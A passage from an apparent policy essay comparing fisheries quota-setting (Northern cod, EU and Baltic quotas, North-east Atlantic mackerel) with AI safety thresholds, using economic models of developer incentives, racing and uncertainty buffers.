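Conservation groups opposed these increases. Oceans North (2025) acknowledged the pressure to help coastal communities but argued that rebuilding the stock required caution. The Independent's *Politicizing science* points out that scientists had placed the stock in the "critical zone" as recently as 2023, and that their March 2025 assessment showed no growth since 2015–16. The department replied that the stock had been stable since 2017 and was larger than earlier assessments suggested.

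In June 2026 the government announced that the stock was in the "healthy zone" for the first time since 1992. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) says the new quota reflects a total harvest rate of 12 per cent. Oceana Canada objects that the department shifted its benchmarks for recovery and played down warning signs, such as a lack of older fish. It also calculates that foreign and recreational fishing bring the total catch to more than 65,000 tonnes.

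Northern cod had not grown in a decade, so new estimates or benchmarks probably explain much of its move from critical to healthy in three years. These may be better than the old ones, but the stock has already collapsed once after scientists overestimated it, which is a good reason to raise the quota more slowly. The present quota is at least much smaller than those of the 1980s, and less than half of what scientists advised for 1989.

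### How European ministers set quotas

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body, recommends a catch for each fish stock, usually one consistent with maximum sustainable yield. The European Commission uses this advice to propose quotas, and national fisheries ministers decide on them.

The Commission sometimes proposes a larger cut than the maximum sustainable yield would require. For sole in the Bay of Biscay in 2027, that standard implied a 9 per cent cut, but the Commission proposed 15 per cent after scientists warned that the stock might still not recover with the smaller cut. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* reports that ministers were due to decide on 14–15 December 2026.

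Many fish stocks also move through other countries' waters. The UK government's *Economic outcomes of annual negotiations for UK fishing opportunities in 2026* (2026) lists talks between Britain and the European Union, talks among those two and Norway, and talks among all the coastal states that share a stock. Britain's quotas from the 2025 talks were worth an estimated £964 million.

Ministers can weigh the advice against jobs and income. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the Baltic allowances for western cod by 88 per cent, eastern cod by 51 per cent and western herring by 45 per cent. Ministers kept all three unchanged, according to 24kurier.pl's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r*. These allowances mostly cover fish that boats catch by accident, and a boat that uses up its allowance may have to stop fishing for healthier species too.

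A quota above the Commission's proposal can still be below the scientific advice. In the same decision, ministers raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71 per cent instead of the proposed 49 per cent. The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* reports that the new limit was lower than scientists had recommended.

### How often quotas exceeded the advice

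Between 2001 and 2015, the European Union and its members set quotas that were, over the whole period, 20 per cent above the catches ICES had advised, according to *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016). The New Economics Foundation, the think tank behind the research, reported in a summary also titled *Landing the blame* (2015) that the excess fell from 33 per cent at the start of the period to 7 per cent at the end.

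Throughout the period, ministers set about seven in ten quotas above the advice, but the average excess among those quotas fell from 42 to 18 per cent. The overall figure of 7 per cent understates the overfishing because it offsets quotas above the advice with others below it, and a low herring quota does not help an overfished cod stock.

Carpenter and colleagues also found that Denmark and Britain obtained the most quota above the scientific advice by weight, according to FishSec's *Report from the New Economics Foundation analyses fishing quota decisions* (2015). This suggests, but does not prove, that those countries pushed for the higher quotas. Ministers negotiate in private, and a country with large fisheries would receive much of any excess, whoever had asked for it.

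LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) explains that European law required sustainable fishing of all stocks by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. The New Economics Foundation (2017) found that Atlantic quotas exceeded scientific advice by 13 per cent in 2016 and 6 per cent in 2017. The 2017 excess was more than 217,000 tonnes across 76 quotas.

According to World Fishing, ministers followed advice on maximum sustainable yield for 81 per cent of the 2026 catch limits on Atlantic stocks that the European Union manages alone. The figure leaves out stocks shared with other countries, so although it suggests further progress, it is not comparable with the earlier ones.

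### The mackerel advice for 2026

North-east Atlantic mackerel is one of those shared stocks. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes in 2025, below the critical limit of 3.07 million. That limit is the smallest spawning stock known to have produced plenty of young fish. ICES advised a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 77 per cent less than the expected catch for 2025.

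In December 2025, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent more than ICES had advised. They took the figure from ICES's own table of scenarios. When a stock falls below 4.12 million tonnes, ICES normally reduces the target fishing rate of 0.191 in proportion:

0.191 × 2.74 ÷ 4.12 ≈ 0.127

That rate gives a catch of 299,010 tonnes. But the stock was also below the critical limit, so ICES applied a stricter rule and advised the catch that would give the stock an even chance of being above that limit in 2027. The four governments could therefore say they had followed a scientific formula, though not the one ICES recommended for a stock in this condition.

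| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Basis | Spawning stock in 2027 (million tonnes) | Chance of being below the limit in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing | 3.22 | 39% |
| 174,357 | ICES advice | 3.07 | 50% |
| 299,010 | Four-country agreement | 2.96 | 57% |
| 604,114 | 20 per cent less than in 2025 | 2.71 | 73% |
| 755,143 | Same as in 2025 | 2.59 | 79% |

The larger total raised the risk by seven percentage points and lowered the expected stock by about 3 per cent. The harm from a single year's excess can therefore seem small compared with the benefit of protecting jobs, but catches exceeded the advice every year from 2016 to 2024, by 2.2 million tonnes in all. Many of those fish would have died of other causes by 2025, but the excess is still large relative to a spawning stock of 2.74 million tonnes.

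### Shares that add up to more than the total

Countries have often exceeded the scientific advice on mackerel because they cannot agree on how to divide the catch. Each sets its own quota based on the share it believes it deserves, and the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Agreement is harder because the fish move between national waters. Iceland's catch, for example, rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 tonnes in 2008.

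The four governments gave themselves 79.45 per cent of the total, according to the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). That left about 61,400 tonnes for the European Union, Greenland and Russia. Russia alone set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

The European Union had urged the other countries to follow ICES's advice, and it based its own provisional limit on 90 per cent of the advised catch. Its fishing industry complained that the agreement rewarded countries that had set themselves inflated quotas in earlier years (Baird Maritime, *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*). If past catches help to justify a larger share, each country has a reason to overfish before the next negotiation.

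Still, the partial agreement was probably better than none. According to World Fishing, the Scottish minister Mairi Gougeon said it would limit the coastal states to about 107.5 per cent of the agreed total, compared with almost 118 per cent without it. On her figures, the coastal states could catch about 321,000 tonnes, and Russia's quota would bring the total to about 389,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised catch.

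### The case for gradual cuts

Gougeon defended the higher total as giving the fishing industry and coastal communities "much needed stability". She described it as a 48 per cent reduction instead of the 70 per cent ICES had advised. Both percentages compare the 2026 figures with the advice for 2025, which countries had exceeded. The agreed total was 60 per cent below the expected catch for 2025.

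A processing plant that closes in a bad year may not reopen when the fish return, so reducing quotas gradually can save jobs that a sudden cut would permanently destroy. The advised catch also varies widely from year to year, and rose by 40 per cent between 2018 and 2019. ICES acknowledges that its forecast for 2027 was sensitive to assumptions, because it had to assume the numbers of two- and three-year-old fish, which made up more than 40 per cent of the expected spawning stock.

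ICES replies that exceeding the advice may reduce the stock's chance of recovery, both in the short term and later. If countries had cut the catch by 20 per cent a year from its 2025 level, they would have needed seven years to bring it below 174,357 tonnes. After the first cut, the stock would still have had a 73 per cent chance of being below the critical limit in 2027.

The four governments seem to accept part of this argument. They asked ICES to test a rule under which the total could fall by at most 20 per cent or rise by at most 25 per cent a year. These limits would not apply when the spawning stock was at or below a trigger level, and ICES would test levels between three and six million tonnes. The rule would protect the industry from sudden changes while the stock was healthy, but allow a sharp cut when it was not. The governments also asked ICES what would happen if catches were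 consistently 10, 20 or 30 per cent above its advice.

### The agreement for 2027

On 30 September 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of at most 352,938 tonnes for 2027, about twice what it had advised for 2026. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reported that British fishermen and processors welcomed the doubling. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported the same advice as an 11 per cent cut, which is also accurate when measured against the expected catch for 2026, because that catch had again exceeded the advice.

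The mackerel spawning stock had risen to about 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical limit. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, puts the expected 2026 catch at about 400,000 tonnes. The institute's mackerel scientist, Are Salthaug, attributes the stock's rise to catches falling by nearly half and to a fair number of two-year-old fish joining the spawning stock.

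The recovery does not show that exceeding the advice was safe. In 2025 ICES forecast a spawning stock of only 2.78 million tonnes in 2026 even if nobody fished that year. Most of the difference must therefore have come from more young fish than expected or from revised estimates, which governments could not have counted on. Salthaug also warns that even if countries follow the new advice, the stock has a 33 per cent risk of falling below the limit in 2028.

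In October 2026 all six coastal parties, including the European Union, accepted ICES's figure as the total quota for 2027, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. They again failed to agree on how to divide it. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters, adopted the same total in November. It set aside 1,765 tonnes for Russia, which voted against the decision, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

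Catches will stay within the total only if the combined national quotas do. If the coastal states again took 107.5 per cent and Russia kept its 2026 quota, the catch would reach about 447,000 tonnes, 27 per cent above the advice. The commission's members have begun to refuse port access and refuelling to vessels carrying Russian mackerel caught above its limit. This may lower that figure, but the members have no similar measures against one another.

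## Why the limits differ, and how far the comparison with fisheries holds

The nine cases differ in what they measure, who decides, and what happens when someone crosses the line.

| Case | What it measures | Who sets the level | Position when set | Effect of crossing | Movement since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | EU lawmakers; the Commission can change it | Just below the four largest models of 2023 | Duties | None; experts advise raising it |
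| American state laws | Training compute (10^26 FLOP), plus revenue | State legislatures | Above every known model of 2023, when the figure first appeared | Duties | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | Director of the NSA | Secret | Voluntary review | Secret |
| Anthropic | Help with weapons; pace of AI research | Anthropic | Above its own models | Stronger safeguards | Mostly harder to cross |
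| OpenAI | Cyber capability | OpenAI | Above its own models | Stronger safeguards; at Critical, a halt until it has specified standards | Definitions unchanged since April 2025 |
| Anterola and colleagues' minimum standards | Success in a simulated cyberattack; pace of AI research | Researchers (proposal) | Already crossed for cyber, not for research | Stronger safeguards | Not adopted |
| MIRI's ceiling | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Researchers (proposal) | Below 50 to 100 existing models | Prohibition | Not adopted |
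| American fisheries | Yearly catch | Regional councils, within scientific advice | Below earlier catches where people were overfishing | Prohibition | Rises and falls with each stock |
| Atlantic cod and mackerel | Yearly catch | Ministers | Cod in 1989: 12% below the previous quota; mackerel in 2026: 60% below the previous catch | Prohibition | Cod: closed in 1992, rising since 2024; mackerel: raised for 2027 |

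Catch limits often force boats to catch less than they did the year before. Among the AI thresholds, only MIRI's ceiling would forbid training runs that companies already carry out. The 10^26 figure and the company thresholds started above existing models, but they are not necessarily lax, since a capability threshold often describes an ability that models do not yet have.

### When a developer wants a higher limit

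A simple model helps explain why developers and the public may want different limits. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose the benefit to society, including the developer, rises in proportion to an AI model's capability, while the expected harm rises with the square of capability. Doubling the capability then doubles the benefit but quadruples the harm:

society's gain = 100 × capability − capability²

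This gain is highest at a capability of 50. A developer that captures 20 per cent of the benefit and bears 10 per cent of the harm makes a different calculation:

developer's gain = 20 × capability − 0.1 × capability²

The best level for society is 50. The developer gains most at 100, but if it captured only 5 per cent of the benefit, it would prefer 25.

| Capability | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
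| Benefit to society | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm to society | 625 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Society's gain | 1,875 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Gain to a developer with 20% of the benefit and 10% of the harm | 437.5 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Gain to a developer with 5% of the benefit and 10% of the harm | 62.5 | 0 | −500 |

In general,

developer's preferred level ÷ society's best level = share of benefit ÷ share of harm.

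A limit set at the level best for society is therefore lower than the developer would choose only if the developer's share of the benefit exceeds its share of the harm. A developer with 20 per cent of the benefit would lose 250 from a limit of 50, while society would gain 2,500. The developer with 5 per cent would stop at 25 anyway, so a limit of 50 would not affect it. Society would have to subsidise that developer to get more capability from it.

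The factor of two depends on how fast harm grows with capability. If harm rose with the cube of capability, the developer with 20 per cent of the benefit would still prefer a level above the best one, but only about 1.4 times as high.

Economists have traditionally worried more about the opposite case, in which inventors invent too little because they capture too little of the benefit. Disasters are different because a company cannot lose more than it has. A company worth $500 billion can bear at most 5 per cent of a $10 trillion disaster, and its share shrinks as the disaster grows. It may bear most of the cost of an ordinary product failure, through lost customers. Developers may therefore want strict limits on everyday faults but loose limits on catastrophic risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harm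 is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace.

### Harm that falls on others

The closest published match to this model is Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They assume that a firm keeps everything it produces with a new technology but bears only part of the damage if the technology turns out to be dangerous. Firms therefore adopt it too early. In one of their examples, a sector would cause damage worth four times its output but bears only half of that damage. It adopts the technology as early as society would want a sector with damage worth twice its output to adopt it.

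Acemoglu and Lensman also estimate how slow adoption should be. They assume a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the danger becomes apparent after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to give it up. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology makes the economy grow faster. Adoption should be slower in that case because a more powerful technology would do more damage, and a short delay sacrifices little in comparison when growth is fast.

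This result assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. If they learn mainly by using the technology, waiting teaches them less. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and recommends a cap on how much a developer may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator does not need to know how much of the benefit and harm falls on the developer. If a developer goes more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps to keep its options open in case of bad news, society benefits from its caution too.

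But Koh and Sanguanmoo consider only developers that are at least as eager as society, so their result doesn't cover the developer with 5 per cent of the benefit. It also requires the regulator to work out the best path from its own information, which no AI regulator can do yet. The result is a better argument for revising limits regularly than for any particular limit.

A uniform rule can also target the wrong activities. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single tax on all sectors cannot produce the best outcome if the most harmful uses are not also the most costly for firms. An AI company might lose more from an embarrassing chatbot than from a cyberattack on strangers. In such cases, they suggest banning the most dangerous uses until society knows more, while allowing the others.

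### The effect of racing

Competition can lead an otherwise cautious developer to take too much risk. Suppose a developer captures 5 per cent of the benefit its AI model creates, and so prefers half the level that is best for society. If it also takes business worth another 15 per cent from rivals, its total gain rises to 20 per cent and it prefers twice the best level. Society gains nothing from the extra 15 per cent, because the rivals lose the same amount.

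An early formal model of an AI race, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, works in a similar way. Each competitor chooses how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of winning, and its choice pushes the others to do the same, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

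In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the problem comes from competition. In the paper, three companies race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and hopes to win customers by arriving first. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research chosen to serve the companies' joint interest, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

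Removing only the contest for customers closes more than 90 per cent of this gap in risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent if the chance is 25 per cent. Removing the contest closes less of the gap if the companies already have to bear all the danger they create. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the first case and 44 per cent in the second.

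These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure the industry. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would devote half their compute to research, and attributed to the contest whatever the other forces could not explain. The common limit leaves out benefits to customers and harm to anyone outside the three companies, so the best pace for society could be faster or slower.

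In the model, safety duties are a weak substitute for a limit on speed. If every company had to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Restraint by one company also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. This supports Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, but it also supports a rule that binds every company.

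### Whether a larger danger stops the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the danger makes no difference to whether companies race, because a disaster would hurt every company, whichever one caused it.

For example, suppose a company believes that its rival will release a dangerous model if it does not do so first. Whichever company releases it, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each company loses 1,000, and an 80 per cent chance that the company that released the model gains 100.

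Release: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

Wait: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

The company releases the model even though it expects to lose. A worse disaster would lower its result equally whether or not it released the model, so it would still prefer to release.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, danger depends on how far the leading company is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. Two companies always race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer a stable outcome.

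The disagreement is mainly about whether one company's restraint reduces the danger. In the example, if the company's waiting led its rival to slow down too, and this halved the chance of disaster, the expected loss from waiting would be 100 and the company would wait. Tan assumes a race already under way in which the loser gets almost nothing. That assumption may fit rival governments better than companies that can all keep selling their products.

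Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide their most capable models, because a company can build a lead before its rivals can respond. In their model, reporting internal capabilities would therefore help slow the race even if nobody set a threshold. Tan suggests making companies liable for the full damage or requiring the winner to share the prize. Liability could deter a company in advance, but nobody could collect damages if humanity went extinct.

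Limits can also move gradually towards what developers want. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) argues that regulators need time to learn which rules are right, and by then the industry may have gained enough money and influence to block them. Callander recommends giving authority to an independent agency early. The evidence from AI and fisheries only partly fits his account. Anthropic has loosened several of its own definitions, but the figures in law have not changed, and the amount by which European fishing quotas exceeded scientific advice shrank between 2001 and 2015.

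### How large a buffer uncertainty justifies

Even people who want the same outcome can disagree about a limit if they do not know where danger begins. Suppose the best guess is 10^27 FLOP, and the true level is within a factor of ten of that guess about two-thirds of the time. In statistical terms, a factor of ten is one standard deviation. Using the same method as for catch limits, a regulator that accepts a 10 per cent chance of setting the limit too high would set it at

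10^27 ÷ 10^1.28 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP,

about 19 times below the best guess. The next table shows how far below the best guess the limit would be under other assumptions.

| Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | 25% chance accepted | 10% chance accepted | 1% chance accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5 times |
| Factor of 3 | 2.1 times | 4.1 times | 13 times |
| Factor of 10 | 4.7 times | 19 times | 212 times |

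Two regulators could agree that danger probably begins at 10^27 FLOP, and on how uncertain that is, but still set limits 45 times apart because one accepts a 25 per cent chance that danger begins below its limit and the other accepts only 1 per cent. The hundredfold gap between MIRI's ceiling and the American state laws therefore need not reflect very different guesses about where danger begins.

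Lowering the limit from the best guess to a nineteenth of it reduces the chance of overshooting from 50 to 10 per cent. On average, this saves 40 per cent of what overshooting would cost, so the lower limit is worthwhile only if the benefits it gives up are worth less than that. If it gives up benefits worth $1 trillion, overshooting would have to cost more than $2.5 trillion to justify it.

The first part of the buffer usually reduces risk the most for the benefits given up. A limit 4.7 times below the best guess reduces the chance of overshooting to 25 per cent. Lowering the limit further, to 19 times below, reduces that chance by another 15 percentage points, so this step is worthwhile only if the harm from overshooting is more than 6.7 times the benefits the step gives up.

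If overshooting the safe level could kill everyone, even a large buffer may be justified. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of economic output a year on reducing AI risk is justified even without counting the benefits to future generations. But a buffer does little to reduce the risk if developers elsewhere exceed the limit.

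Better evidence reduces how much customers lose when a regulator is cautious. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year. It can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is. In Gan's example, under a policy that works even if productivity is fairly low, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years. If the regulator knew that productivity matched the central assumption, the loss could fall to 4.1 per cent.

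Some economic theory has not favoured a buffer. Memarzadeh and Boettiger describe a line of research, beginning with a 1979 proof, that concluded fisheries managers should allow the same catch, or even a larger one, when they are less certain. They trace this advice to flaws in the standard theory, including assumptions that stopped measurement errors from building up over the years.

### What fishing and AI have in common

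Other work has applied ideas from fisheries to AI, but to different questions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) draws on the Gordon–Schaefer fishery model to study AI agents that share a limited supply of energy. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers how communities could govern shared data, models and compute. This section instead compares catch limits with AI safety thresholds to see whether methods for limiting one risky activity would work for the other.

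In both fisheries and frontier AI, competition puts those who hold back at a disadvantage, but rules can change this. Webster points out that medieval English commons had many rules about who could use them, and that powerful outsiders caused much of the overgrazing.

The safe limit is also uncertain in both fields, but probably much more so for AI. A typical error in the overfishing limit for a fish stock might be a factor of 1.65, compared with the assumed factor of ten for AI. A fisheries council that accepted a 10 per cent chance of overfishing would therefore set the catch about 1.9 times below its best estimate of the limit. If the typical error were a factor of ten, the same 10 per cent chance would put the catch about 19 times below the best estimate.

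The third similarity is that the people who assess the danger are often not the people who decide. AI governance is closer to European fisheries, where ministers may set catch limits above scientific advice, than to American ones, where the advice is binding. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, for example, but cannot lower Anthropic's threshold. The American experience suggests that binding advice would help, provided the advisers could reliably measure the danger.

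### Where the comparison breaks down

Scientists measure many fish stocks every year or every few years, so managers can find and correct mistakes. Northern cod survived its collapse, though recovery took more than three decades. AI developers can also recover from some mistakes. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for 19 days, which would have been impossible if users had been able to download it. But a catastrophe could be permanent, and it might be the first clear evidence that a limit was too high. Trial and error, which is a reasonable way to set catch limits, is therefore dangerous for setting limits on the most capable AI models.

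Fishers also deplete the fish they depend on, so falling profits can create support for stricter rules. Webster uses the term "profit disconnect" for cases where users can keep making money while they overexploit a resource. A "power disconnect" occurs when those who suffer the damage have little political influence.

Both problems are probably worse for AI than for fisheries. A more dangerous model may also be more useful, so a developer's revenue can rise along with the risk. Much of the harm would fall on people who are not its customers and have no say in its decisions. Overfishing also harms other people, and AI developers suffer from their own accidents, so the difference is one of degree. OpenAI, for instance, had to stop training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026.

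Reducing competition would solve less of the problem in AI than in fishing. A single owner of a fishery would usually limit its catch, because it would bear most of the future losses from overfishing. A single AI developer would have no rivals to fear, but it would still bear only part of the harm to everyone else.

Open access starts the race in a fishery, but in Gan's model it can end the race between AI companies. If every company publishes its research findings immediately, none can get ahead. One boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others, but companies can all use the same idea. This result is not a strong argument for publishing everything, because real AI companies publish late and keep some research private, and openness would also help foreign rivals.

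A catch limit caps how much fish can be caught, while most AI thresholds only impose duties on developers whose models exceed them. Evidence that binding catch limits reduce overfishing is therefore more relevant to MIRI's ceiling than to the European or American compute thresholds. The closest fishing equivalent of those thresholds would be a rule that large boats must carry inspectors.

A large buffer is also harder to justify for a ceiling than for a trigger. A ceiling 19 times too low would prevent people from building many useful models, whereas a trigger 19 times too low would mostly lead to unnecessary tests and paperwork. It therefore makes sense to set a trigger well below a ceiling. MIRI's proposed ceiling is nevertheless below the European trigger, because MIRI accepts very large sacrifices to prevent extinction.
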